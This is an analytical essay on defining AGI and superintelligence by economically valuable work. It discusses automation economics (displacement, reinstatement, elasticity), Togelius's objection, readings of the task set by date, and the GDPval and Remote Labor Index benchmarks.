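There is less evidence on tasks that have vanished. The Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove old job titles from its index, because they may come back, so Autor and colleagues could not use it to count lost work. They did find that a new title's use in books typically falls by 20% to 50% over the three to five decades after it enters the index. Another sign of lost work is that private household servants fell from 6% of US employment in 1910 to 0.5% in 2000.

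Two of the patents in the study show different ways for a person to lose a task. A 1976 patent covers an automatic mail processor. Letters still need sorting, but a machine does it, so the task keeps its benefit and no longer earns a person a wage. A 1979 patent covers a wash-and-wear coat, which reduces the need for anyone, human or machine, to press it, so pressing the coat loses its benefit as well as its wage.

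Demand can also disappear because customers stop wanting the product, as in Nilsson's example of buggy whips, which people stopped needing when they bought cars. Even then the task may not vanish completely, since a few enthusiasts still drive carriages and someone still makes whips for them.

### Displacement and reinstatement

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that combines automation with the arrival of new tasks. Their 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks* treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital (machines, software and other equipment).

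Suppose an economy has ten tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and the money pays only for the labor or machines that do the task. People do six of the tasks and machines do four, so wages are 60% of income. If machines take over one more task, wages fall to 50% of income, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so buyers have more to spend on everything, including the five tasks people still do. This productivity effect pushes wages up, so the total paid to workers can rise even as their share falls.

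Now suppose two new tasks appear, people are better at both, and spending spreads evenly over all twelve tasks. People then do seven of the twelve, and the wage share recovers to 58%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks of this kind always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

Reinstatement may not keep up with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from US industry data that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. Autor and colleagues similarly find that automation reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, while augmentation did not increase it more, though they caution that their measures are too rough to be conclusive.

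A new task reinstates labour only if employers have a reason to give it to people. So far they usually have, because most machines do one kind of thing, while a laid-off weaver, for example, can perhaps retrain as a wind turbine technician. If AI could learn a new task as readily as a person, employers might never hire anyone to do it. Such a task would not appear in the count of job titles, which covers only work that people do. Autor and colleagues consider it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure those tasks.

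### Why automated work can lose its share of spending

When machines make a task cheap, its value then depends on how buyers respond to the new price. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers replace one good or task with another when relative prices change.

Imagine an economy that spends 60% of its money on farm goods and 40% on everything else. Machines then cut the price of farm goods to a hundredth of what it was, while other prices stay the same. In the standard model, a good's share of spending is proportional to its initial share times its price raised to the power of one minus the elasticity. Writing σ for the elasticity and *p* for the new price as a fraction of the old one, farming's new share is

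0.6 × *p*^(1 − σ) / (0.6 × *p*^(1 − σ) + 0.4)

Here *p* is 0.01. If σ is 0.5, then *p*^(1 − σ) is the square root of 0.01, which is 0.1. The top of the fraction is then 0.06 and the bottom is 0.46, so farming's share is 13%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Purchases of farm goods relative to everything else | Farming's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rise 10 times | 13% |
| 1 | Rise 100 times | 60% |
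| 2 | Rise 10,000 times | 99% |

Buyers purchase more farm goods in every case. At an elasticity of 0.5, relative purchases rise only tenfold while the price falls a hundredfold, so spending shifts to other things. At an elasticity of 1, the extra purchases exactly offset the lower price, so farming's share of spending stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, buyers give up so many other goods for cheap farm goods that nearly all of the economy's money goes to farming.

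Automated work therefore loses its share of value only when the elasticity is below 1. The share then keeps falling as long as the price does, and another hundredfold price cut would take farming from 13% to about 1.5%. "Value" here means exchange value. Use value doesn't fall in this example, since people end up with more food than before.

### Evidence on the elasticity

The history of farming fits an elasticity below 1, but it is not a clean test. The long-run figures are for employment rather than spending, and machines can replace farm workers whatever happens to spending on food. Americans also became much richer, and households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price doesn't change. The formula leaves out this effect of income. The data show that farm work lost most of its weight, but not how much of the loss came from falling prices.

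Computing seems to have followed the opposite pattern. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and roughly another thousandfold since. A calculation now costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 1980, yet computing almost certainly takes a larger share of spending, because people kept finding new uses for it. This suggests an elasticity above 1, at least over those decades.

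The number also depends on how narrowly one defines the goods. Shoppers switch easily between two brands of bread, but not between bread and housing. Tasks vary in the same way. A hospital cannot replace surgery with more diagnosis, however cheap diagnosis becomes, but a publisher might easily replace human translation with cheap machine translation.

Research on automation doesn't settle the matter either. Autor and colleagues find that employment and total wages fall in occupations exposed to automation patents. But both can fall even if spending on the occupation's output rises, because the money may go to the owners of the machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks and uses 0.5 in its simulations. Korinek and Suh call the figure standard in the literature but don't estimate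 it.

It seems reasonable to assume an elasticity below 1 for broad categories such as food, and for the steps of a production process in which every step is necessary, but it would be a mistake to assume it for every task.

### Bottleneck and accessory work

In his 2025 paper, Restrepo asks what people would still do in an economy with AGI. He makes two main assumptions. One is that computers can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, given a finite amount of compute (computing resources). The other is that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then divides work into two types:

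- Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order.
- Work is accessory if the economy can grow without limit while both its amount and the value of one more unit stay limited. Possible examples are crafts, literature, hospitality and judicial work.

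Restrepo used the word "accessory" in a July 2025 draft and replaced it with "supplementary" in October. In both, he says that academic economists' work may belong in this category.

Work can be accessory only if demand for it eventually levels off, which the formula in the farming example doesn't allow. Under that formula, if the quantity of one task stays fixed while everything else grows, an additional unit of that task becomes more and more valuable, whatever the elasticity, so every task is a bottleneck.

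Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He reasons that the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. If only people did one of the bottleneck tasks, its output would stay the same while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy. At some point it becomes worthwhile to put compute into that task too, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that people would specialise in the tasks where they are least far behind.

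Some accessory work may stay entirely with people, because the compute needed to do it would produce more value elsewhere. Suppose that replicating an hour of a potter's work takes 1,000 units of compute, and that each unit could produce 5 cents' worth of output elsewhere. Replacing the potter then costs $50 an hour, so the potter keeps the job only by charging no more than that. Human wages therefore cannot rise above the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at a constant level, so this ceiling stays fixed while the economy grows, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

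Building enough computing capacity to match every human brain could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all the world's computers today and perhaps 10^54 in the long run. By these estimates, today's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match all eight billion people, unless AI needs much less computing than a brain for the same work.

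The value of human tasks could also change abruptly. If compute is scarce, businesses automate each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but businesses don't know how to automate some tasks, they automate each one as soon as someone works out how. People who do the remaining tasks may earn a large premium because those tasks limit production. Their wages drop suddenly when someone works out how to automate the last of their tasks.

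Restrepo's model has no role for new tasks because it starts with a fixed list of all valuable work. He describes AGI as able to do "all work currently accomplished by humans", which leaves open whether it could do work that nobody has thought of yet. But if the fixed list includes future work, AGI can do that too, by assumption. People might still take up new accessory tasks in such an economy, but only where their labour cost less than the compute. There would be no more reinstatement in the older sense, in which people get the new tasks because machines can't do them.

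### Four scenarios for the transition

Korinek and Suh also begin with a fixed set of small, "atomistic" tasks, and rank them by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially over time. They simulate four scenarios, and what happens to wages depends heavily on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

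| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no maximum, and machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complexity has a maximum, which machines reach in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
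| Aggressive AGI | Complexity has a maximum, which machines reach in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that only they can do, because displaced workers crowd into those tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as automation continues. Wages recover after the bout of automation because growth in capital makes workers scarce again relative to machines.

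Different baselines explain the apparent conflict between the collapse in wages and Restrepo's claim that workers as a group would earn at least as much with AGI as before it. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation fall back to what people would earn if machines could do nothing, so workers lose all that they had gained from working alongside machines. Neither result implies that workers would earn as much as they do today.

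Korinek and Suh accept that innovation creates new jobs, but they argue that these jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, became a job only after the invention of generative AI. It consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and trying again, all of which people did long before. On this view, new jobs could keep appearing forever, but an AI able to do all the atomistic tasks could do each new job as soon as it appeared. Korinek and Suh count planning and coordination as atomistic tasks, and their argument depends on this. If combining tasks in a new way required a skill missing from their list, people might keep some new jobs for longer.

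In the business-as-usual scenario, human-only tasks never run out because AI never becomes fully general. This is hard to take literally, since human brains are finite and people presumably cannot perform tasks of unlimited complexity. Korinek and Suh therefore also consider a maximum level of complexity. They suggest that the endless supply of human-only tasks could instead represent tasks that society chooses not to automate. Even an endless supply may not protect wages if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. In a simulation where a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years.

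The tasks that society reserves for people are the most likely source of lasting human work in the model. Korinek and Suh call them "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough such jobs, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. New nostalgic jobs could presumably appear if people came to want a human in roles that don't exist yet. But the preference for humans may not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people would become hard to defend, and a sufficiently convincing robot could work as a priest without the congregation knowing.

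## Whether changing value defeats the definition

Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, uses this history of changing work to argue against defining AGI or superintelligence as technology that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He also thinks AGI is a useless and even misleading concept.

### Togelius's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

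1. When a technology outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, that work becomes much less valuable and people mostly stop doing it.
2. People find new economically valuable work to do instead.
3. Nobody can presume that a technology will be better than people at work they took up in response to that same technology.
4. Therefore, nobody can presume that a technology will still outperform people at most valuable work once the economy has responded to it.

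Togelius supports the first two premises with history. Someone living a thousand years ago could barely have imagined that few people would farm, manufacture things or fight, and that many would be management consultants, financial controllers, rheumatologists or software developers. He offers less evidence for the third premise, saying that it seems "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than us at whatever we came up with in response to it.

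He also imagines taking a large language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery to run it. The model couldn't sow fields, milk cows, build a boat or fight an enemy. It could give advice on all of these, but a farming economy can support only a few advisers, because most people have to work in the fields. To make good use of the model, its owner would first have to develop the whole economy, which would take generations.

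The example shows that the same system can be worth a great deal in one economy and very little in another, but this doesn't mean the system would perform any worse in the past. The model might give better advice than any adviser alive and still have few customers.

Togelius's argument combines two objections. The first is that an AI may never stay ahead of people for long, because they keep moving to new work. If that is true, nobody will build what the definition describes, but the definition could still be perfectly clear. The second is that a system could start or stop counting as a superintelligence without any change in the system. This is an objection to the definition itself, though not always a decisive one. A supercomputer also stops counting as one when faster machines come along, and people still find the word useful. But they don't treat being a supercomputer as a permanent property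 of a machine, and most people seem to treat superintelligence as permanent.

### Why "all" behaves differently from "most"

A definition that says "most" depends on how much each task is worth. In the earlier farming example, a fall in food prices cut farming's share of spending from 60% to 13%. If value means spending, a machine that outperformed people only at farm work would do most of the valuable work before the change and only a small part afterwards. It would then no longer count as superintelligent, even though people still valued all the same tasks.

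This can't happen under a definition that says "all". Farming counts as one of the tasks whether it takes 60% of spending or 13%, and the AI has to be better at it in either case. Only the entry or exit of a task can affect the result, assuming that human skill stays the same:

| Change in the economy | If the AI is better than humans at the task | If the AI is not better |
|---|---|---|
| A task becomes valuable | No effect | The AI loses the title if it had it |
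| A task stops being valuable | No effect | The AI gains the title if this was its only weak task |

Togelius's first premise therefore doesn't matter to a definition that covers all economically valuable tasks. The work that loses value through automation is work that the AI already does better than people, so that loss can't stop the AI from meeting the definition. The AI can stop meeting it only if people take up new work that it does no better than they do.

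Under the "all" definition, his language model is also no longer an example of a system whose status changes over time. It can't milk cows, which was valuable work in the past and still is, so it fails the definition at both dates. A better example would be a robot that could do everything a medieval village needed but couldn't write software. It would count as superintelligent in the village but not in a modern city.

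The definition is immune to changes in tasks' shares of spending only if any positive value is enough for a task to count. Under that rule, an AI that was bad at making buggy whips would not qualify as superintelligent, because a few enthusiasts still buy them. A judge could avoid this result by ignoring tasks below an arbitrary threshold, such as 0.01% of spending. But tasks would then enter and leave the set as their shares crossed the threshold, so gradual changes in demand would matter again.

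### Lower prices and use value

Togelius's first premise is also open to doubt. Automated work doesn't always lose its share of spending, as computing shows, and even when it does, it can keep its use value. A "most" definition is therefore more stable if it measures use value, which removes the effect of falling prices, though not the effect of new kinds of work. Suppose people get 60 units of benefit from farm work and 40 from everything else. After automation, food is cheap but still provides at least 60 units, so farming still accounts for most of the benefit. But if new kinds of work later add another 50 units, farming's share falls to 60 out of 150, or 40%.

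Use value also helps with an older and broader doubt. It arose in a weekly LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, which KatjaGrace (2014) opened in September 2014 in *Superintelligence Reading Group*. By October, in *Superintelligence 6*, the group had reached the chapter on how quickly human-level AI might become superintelligent. Somebody suggested measuring productivity, in economically useful products, instead of intelligence. The commenter NxGenSentience, in *All of NxGenSentience's Comments + Replies*, objected that superintelligence would probably transform society, and asked what kind of economic system would exist in the 22nd or 23rd century. On this view, economics as we know it depends on scarcity and will be relevant only for an "eyeblink" of human history.

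Taken to its limit, this doubt exposes a flaw in the formula. If nothing had a price or earned a wage, a definition based on exchange value would have an empty task set. The statement "the AI is better at every task in the set" would then be true of any system, even a pocket calculator, because there would be no task at which it fails. Every system would therefore count as superintelligent. The "most" version would have no answer, because a proportion of zero tasks is undefined.

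Such an economy may never exist, because land and other people's time would probably stay scarce however good the machines became. NxGenSentience illustrates it mainly with an episode of *Star Trek*. But a definition of superintelligence should still work in a world that superintelligence has changed. A definition that counts use value would work there, because people would still benefit from food and medicine after these became free.

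### Whether people would be better at the new work

The third premise matters most, because under "all" a system can stop counting as superintelligent only if new work appears. There are good reasons to expect people to find new work. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will keep inventing profitable ways to fit in with automated production, and will spend the wealth it creates on human pursuits. In an essay summarised on Slashdot, a commentator named Thompson expects people's liking for human company to sustain an economy of human labour. His examples range from podcast audiences to romantic partners.

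But people can have new jobs without being better at them than the AI. They may work because the AI's time is worth more elsewhere, as in the example of the drawings and phone calls, or because customers want a human, as Thompson expects. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* lists jobs that people might keep even if transformative AI outperformed them in all cognitive and physical labour. None of these jobs disqualifies an AI as superintelligent, provided that the definition ignores cost and exempts tasks where people want a human for its own sake. A new job disqualifies the AI only if the AI does the actual work no better than a person.

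In Togelius's historical examples, the machines were worse than people at the new jobs; a tractor could not do a rheumatologist's work. But a tractor can't learn new tasks, so it is weak evidence about a system that can. An economics professor commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* complains that fellow economists tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a normal technology and a tool in people's hands. Togelius's third premise is most convincing to someone who shares this assumption.

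Even so, an AI's performance on existing work is a biased guide to how it would do on the work people take up after its release. People who lose their jobs look for things that machines do badly, so the new work is likely to include the AI's weaknesses. A system that beat humans at 99% of randomly chosen tasks could do much worse on these new ones.

The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. Much of the new work would probably involve the AI itself. If people may use that AI, they will always do at least as well as it does alone, and no system will ever qualify. The comparison group must therefore work without using the AI that is being judged.

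### Learning each new task before people do

A more direct reply to Togelius is that a sufficiently general AI could learn new work as people do, only faster. When a new job appears, people are beginners too, so the AI doesn't need to know the job in advance. It only needs to perform better than people while both learn. *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) describes this sort of system, an AI that could learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. According to the post, no such AI existed in August 2025.

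For the reply to work, several things would have to be true:

- The AI learns from as little experience as people do. A new job has no textbooks and few past examples, so a system that needs millions of examples would fall behind at the start.
- The AI gets the chance to practise. It may need customers, instruments, a body or a licence, and an AI that nobody allows into an operating theatre will not learn a new kind of surgery there.
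- The learning belongs to the same system. If its developer has to train a new model for each new job, the old model loses the title and the new model gains it.
- The AI is never behind for long. Under a strict "all", it can't be behind at all.

The last condition is more demanding than it seems. Suppose that 50 new tasks become valuable each year, and that people are ahead at each one for a week before the AI overtakes them. At any given time, people are then ahead at almost one task on average (50 divided by 52). If the tasks appear at random times, the AI counts as superintelligent only about 38% of the time. It would gain and lose that status many times a year, even though it needs only a week to overtake people at each new task.

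A sensible definition would count a new task only after people and the AI have both had, say, a year to practise. The AI in the example would then still qualify as superintelligent. An AI that took five years to catch up would not, and should not, because its slowness would be a limit on its ability.

If Korinek and Suh are right that new jobs only recombine old tasks, the objection is easier to answer, because an AI that already beat humans at all the old tasks would have little left to learn. Otherwise, the reply depends entirely on how well the AI learns, which tests of existing skills don't measure. Togelius is right that nobody should presume an AI will be better than humans at new work, but people could find out by giving it some.

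### Four ways to date the task set

The definition also needs to specify when a task must be valuable to count, and there are four main options. The current-date reading counts tasks that are valuable at the moment of judgement. The fixed-date reading counts tasks that were valuable in a named year. The after-adjustment reading counts tasks that are valuable once the economy has adapted to the AI being judged. The all-times reading counts all tasks that have ever been or will ever be valuable.

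Suppose the economy in 2029 consists of two jobs, farming and accounting. A company has built an AI that is better than any human at both, but does not release it until 2030, when it starts running farm robots all over the country. The robots break down in muddy fields, and by 2035 many people earn a living by repairing them. The AI is worse than humans at this job because its mechanical hands are too clumsy. Neither the AI nor human skill changes between 2029 and 2035.

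| Reading | Tasks that count | In 2029 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-date | Farming and accounting in 2029; repair as well in 2035 | Superintelligent | Not superintelligent |
| Fixed-date (2029) | Farming and accounting | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |
| After-adjustment | Farming, accounting and repair | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent |
| All-times | These three and every other past or future task | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent |

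Only the current-date reading gives different answers for the same AI. The other three avoid this, but each has its own problems.

### Judging by today's tasks

The current-date reading is the most natural reading of "economically valuable", and the easiest to apply, because a judge can observe what people pay for now. It also suits someone who wants to know whether employers still need human skills this year. For that person, the 2035 result is correct, because the farms can't run without human repairers.

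The drawback is that the company's AI stops counting as superintelligent because of its own success. If the company had kept the AI in the laboratory, nobody would have needed to repair farm robots, and the AI would still count as superintelligent.

An AI can also start to meet the definition without improving. Suppose an AI beats humans at every valuable task except ironing shirts. A clothing company then invents a shirt that never creases, and people stop paying for ironing. The AI now counts as superintelligent, though it irons no better than before. A change of fashion or a law against the task could have the same effect.

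Use value doesn't prevent this, because nobody benefits from ironing a shirt that has no creases. The case is a little different if the AI itself invented the shirt, since making a human skill unnecessary may be a greater achievement than matching it, as a vaccine can be better than good nursing. But the definition compares how well the AI and humans do each task, and inventing the shirt hasn't made the AI any better at ironing.

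### Fixing a year

Naming a year in the definition prevents all of this, because no task can enter or leave the set afterwards. Some people seem to have a fixed date in mind without saying so. In *My AI timelines have sped up*, Irpan (2020) defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. A LessWrong commenter on the post objected that machines now do more than 95% of the work people did 200 years ago, which was mostly farming, but we don't spend 95% of GDP on farming.

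The commenter asked what the 95% could mean, and suggested 95% of GDP spent on computing, 95% unemployment, or computers doing 95% of the jobs that people do today. The last is a fixed-date reading, which worried the commenter because jobs can change until neither a human nor a computer is clearly doing the old one. For example, managers now type their own letters on computers, so it is hard to say who or what took over the work of the typing pool. A capability test avoids this difficulty, since a judge can still give a machine a page of dictation and see how well it types.

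The more serious problem is that an old list of tasks can make the test too easy. Thompson puts agriculture at 81% of US employment in 1810, so tractors, milking machines and combine harvesters would do most of the valuable work on a list from around 1800. Spinning and weaving machines would raise the share further. The commenter's 95% is only a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Together, these machines would pass a "most" test for AGI based on that list, though nobody would call them intelligent.

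A list of economically valuable tasks from 1800 is much harder to satisfy if the definition requires "all" of them, because it includes teaching, midwifery, practising law and writing novels, which no collection of farm machinery can do. The list would still be too easy, because an AI could pass without being able to write software, design an aircraft or treat an infection with antibiotics. A list from 2026 will probably look just as incomplete to people in 2226.

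The judge also has to decide whether to fix the humans used for comparison, as well as the list of tasks. A surgeon in 1800 operated without anaesthetics or any knowledge of germs, so surpassing that surgeon is a low standard. Surpassing today's surgeons is a much higher one, but their skill keeps changing, and an AI could stop counting as superintelligent because they improved. It seems best to fix both and state the year, as in "better than the humans of 2026 at the valuable work of 2026". This describes an ability that the AI can't lose when the economy changes, and it doesn't imply that the AI can do new kinds of work.

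A fixed date is also useful for purposes other than judging intelligence. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), another LessWrong user, robo, argued for measuring the value of work as it stands today, before the economy adjusts. Robo imagined someone in 1800 who wants to know how important mechanised farm equipment will be, and who telephones the year 2025 to ask what share of the economy it accounts for. The share is tiny. The caller then learns that the share for top hats is also tiny, and concludes that neither will matter much. Farm machinery has a small share partly because it made food so cheap, while top hats have a small share because hardly anyone wants them. Measured by the values of 1800, the two would look completely different.

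### Waiting for the economy to adjust

Robo was replying to a proposal from ParrotRobot, who had called the Charter's definition painfully vague. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, but ParrotRobot thought it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot thought the definition naturally meant that AI would still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted. More than half of GDP would then go to AI, and much less than half to labour.

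This reading answers Togelius more directly than the others because it counts the new work from the beginning. The company's AI does not qualify as superintelligent in 2029, because its release will create repair work that it does badly, so it has no such status to lose later.

Robo worried that ParrotRobot's version would miss an important case, in which AI could do all remote work at almost no cost while human manual work stayed valuable. ParrotRobot replied that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, since AI obviously couldn't do most of what they did all day. ParrotRobot also objected that under Robo's reading, people might have to say that AGI had arrived merely because they had gradually written more software over 50 years. That objection concerns whether a collection of separate programs can count as one AI, more than it concerns dates. Nilsson's employment test also left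 that question open.

A bigger difficulty is that ParrotRobot's definition treats income and tasks as interchangeable measures. If AI took over 60% of all tasks and their share of spending then shrank as farming's did in the earlier example, AI would do most of the tasks but earn only a small part of the income. The commenter on Irpan's post noticed a similar problem with requiring spending on computing to be 20 times all wages, which is close to the ratio of 95% to 5%. The commenter thought this requirement was clear enough, but doubted that spending would ever reach that level, even with strongly superhuman AI.

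Changing "most" to "all" removes the difficulty about income, because only the list of tasks matters. But a judge in 2029 would still have to predict which jobs the AI will create, and would probably not think of repairing robots in muddy fields. It is also unclear how long to wait. American farm employment was still falling after most of a century of mechanisation, and by then many other inventions had changed the economy as well.

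The after-adjustment reading also makes the result depend on whether people use the AI. Suppose a second company builds an AI with exactly the same abilities, but it costs so much to run that no farm ever buys it. There are no robots in the fields and no repair jobs, so the economy has nothing to adjust to. Under this reading, the expensive AI is superintelligent and the cheap one is not. A ban on the cheap AI would make it superintelligent too. The reading prevents an AI from ceasing to count as superintelligent after its release, but it gives each AI a different test, and an AI that changes the world more may face a harder one.

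### Counting every task, past and future

The all-times reading gives every AI the same test, regardless of when the judge applies it or whether anyone uses the AI, as long as the same future follows. Togelius's third premise would not count against an AI that passed, because the test would already include any work that people invented in response.

If the definition includes future tasks, nobody can confirm that an AI meets it. Finding one task that people do better proves that an AI fails, but an AI that succeeds at every known task might still fail at one invented later. Scientists also accept general laws on incomplete evidence, so this alone doesn't defeat the definition. If an AI had learned each of the last thousand new tasks faster than people did, we could reasonably expect it to learn the next one. That evidence would be weaker than it looked, however, if people kept choosing new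 work because the AI was bad at it.

The definition also covers tasks that were valuable in the past, such as making flint arrowheads. The AI has to make better arrowheads than humans, but the best makers died thousands of years ago, so they can't be tested against it. This is more a practical difficulty than an objection, since a judge could compare the AI's arrowheads with those made by today's hobbyists or held in museums.

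A less obvious problem is that the task set still depends on what happens to the economy. If humanity died out in 2040, no task would become valuable to people after that, so an AI built in 2029 would face an easier test than if humanity had survived. Whether it counted as superintelligent would depend on events long after anyone had examined it. Removing this dependence would require the definition to include tasks that could be valuable in some possible economy, and then it would no longer matter whether anyone ever paid for them.

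A more modest version would count every task that has been valuable up to the date of judgement. Nobody would need to predict anything. Tasks would never leave the list, so the AI that couldn't iron shirts would still fail after someone invented a shirt that never creases. New tasks would still join the list, so the company's AI would still lose its title in 2035. A system could therefore lose the title because the economy changed, but could gain it only by improving.

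## How tests, surveys and contracts fix the list of tasks

Applying an economic criterion requires turning "economically valuable tasks" into a list, and the choice of list usually also sets the date used to judge the tasks' value. OpenAI had to choose which occupations to include in *GDPval*, its benchmark of real work, before writing any tasks, and that choice required figures from a particular year. Benchmarks therefore follow the fixed-date reading more or less automatically. Surveys of experts mostly leave the year open, and a reported term of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used a sum of money instead of a list of tasks.

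### An occupational list from 2024

OpenAI drew up its list from US data for 2024. It selected nine sectors by their shares of GDP in the second quarter. It then used wage estimates for May to choose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to five in each sector.

Because a sector had to account for more than 5% of GDP to qualify, a small economic change could alter the list. If OpenAI redrew the list after a sector's share fell from 5.1% to 4.9%, all of that sector's occupations would drop out, and a model's score could rise or fall without any change to the model. Keeping the 2024 list avoids this but leaves out any work that has become valuable since.

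Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220 of them, five per occupation. Every occupation therefore carries the same weight, however much its workers earn in total. OpenAI estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage, but the main score doesn't weight tasks by that value. The score therefore doesn't directly measure performance on "most economically valuable work" if that phrase means most work by dollar value.

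To grade the work, OpenAI asked other experts in the same occupation to rank unlabelled deliverables, one by a human professional and the rest by AI models. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. They could sometimes recognize a model by its style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but each model was compared nine times on each of the 220 tasks, which should even out much of the disagreement.

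In the results OpenAI published in October 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human professional's. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that comparison, so the figure doesn't show what AI can do now. It also counts ties as successes, so a model could score 100% by only matching experienced professionals on every task. The economic definition of superintelligence wouldn't count those ties.

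### Projects that freelancers had already done

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected valuable work from online freelancers rather than from national statistics. The researchers hired 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them for samples of past projects, each with the original brief, the input files and the finished work. After screening these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. People had spent more than 6,000 hours on them, for about $144,000.

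Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues removed those that involve physical labour, those whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and those whose results graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). That left 43 categories, and the final set covers 23. People pay for work in all 64, so the selection of valuable tasks in the index depended a good deal on how easy they were to grade.

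The index has no single reference year. Of the projects whose completion dates Mazeika and colleagues know, most were finished within the previous five years. The prices are the original ones, not adjusted for inflation. The list of projects is still fixed, and one of the index's measures, "autoflation", depends on that. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete it. If the set had two projects, costing $200 and $800, and an AI could do the smaller one for $10, the total would fall from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation would be 19%. Like a consumer price index with a fixed basket of goods, autoflation can show AI making old projects cheaper but doesn't count new kinds of project.

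Graders compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and judged whether it was at least as good and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three graders judged each AI deliverable, and the majority decided. They agreed 94% of the time, far more often than OpenAI's experts did, probably because many failures were obvious. One common failure was an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

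The best system in October 2025, an agent named Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money available ($1,720 of $143,991). The two measures can also rank systems differently. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). On 240 projects, that is five completed against four, which is too small a difference to say much about which model was better. But it does show that anyone measuring "most economically valuable work" must first choose a unit, such as projects or dollars.

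### How both scores can be right

GPT-5 took both tests, which makes the contrast easier to study.

| | *GDPval* | Mazeika and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
| Date of the list | US economic data for 2024 | Mostly the five years before October 2025 |
| Average time for a human | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
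| Question for the graders | Which deliverable is better? | Is it as good as the human's, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |

The greater length of freelance projects could explain much of the gap. Suppose a project has four steps, each as hard as one of OpenAI's tasks, and failing any step ruins the project. An AI that succeeds at each step 39% of the time would complete 0.39⁴, or 2.3%, of the projects. That is close to GPT-5's actual score, but the match is partly luck, because real steps vary in difficulty and an AI that fails at one may be more likely to fail at the next. OpenAI also found that models won less often on tasks that take humans longer.

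The kind of work differs too. Mazeika and colleagues describe OpenAI's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own projects include game development, architecture, animation and audio production. In 2025, AI agents often could not check visual work for mistakes. They did well on projects that were mainly text, simple code, sound or a single image, and one agent completed an interactive data chart that only required writing code.

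A high score on OpenAI's benchmark is therefore evidence that AI could help professionals with much of their desk work, while a low score on the index is evidence that it couldn't take over whole commissions. These results are compatible, and they support the earlier point that an AI can be good at many small tasks and still do the whole job badly.

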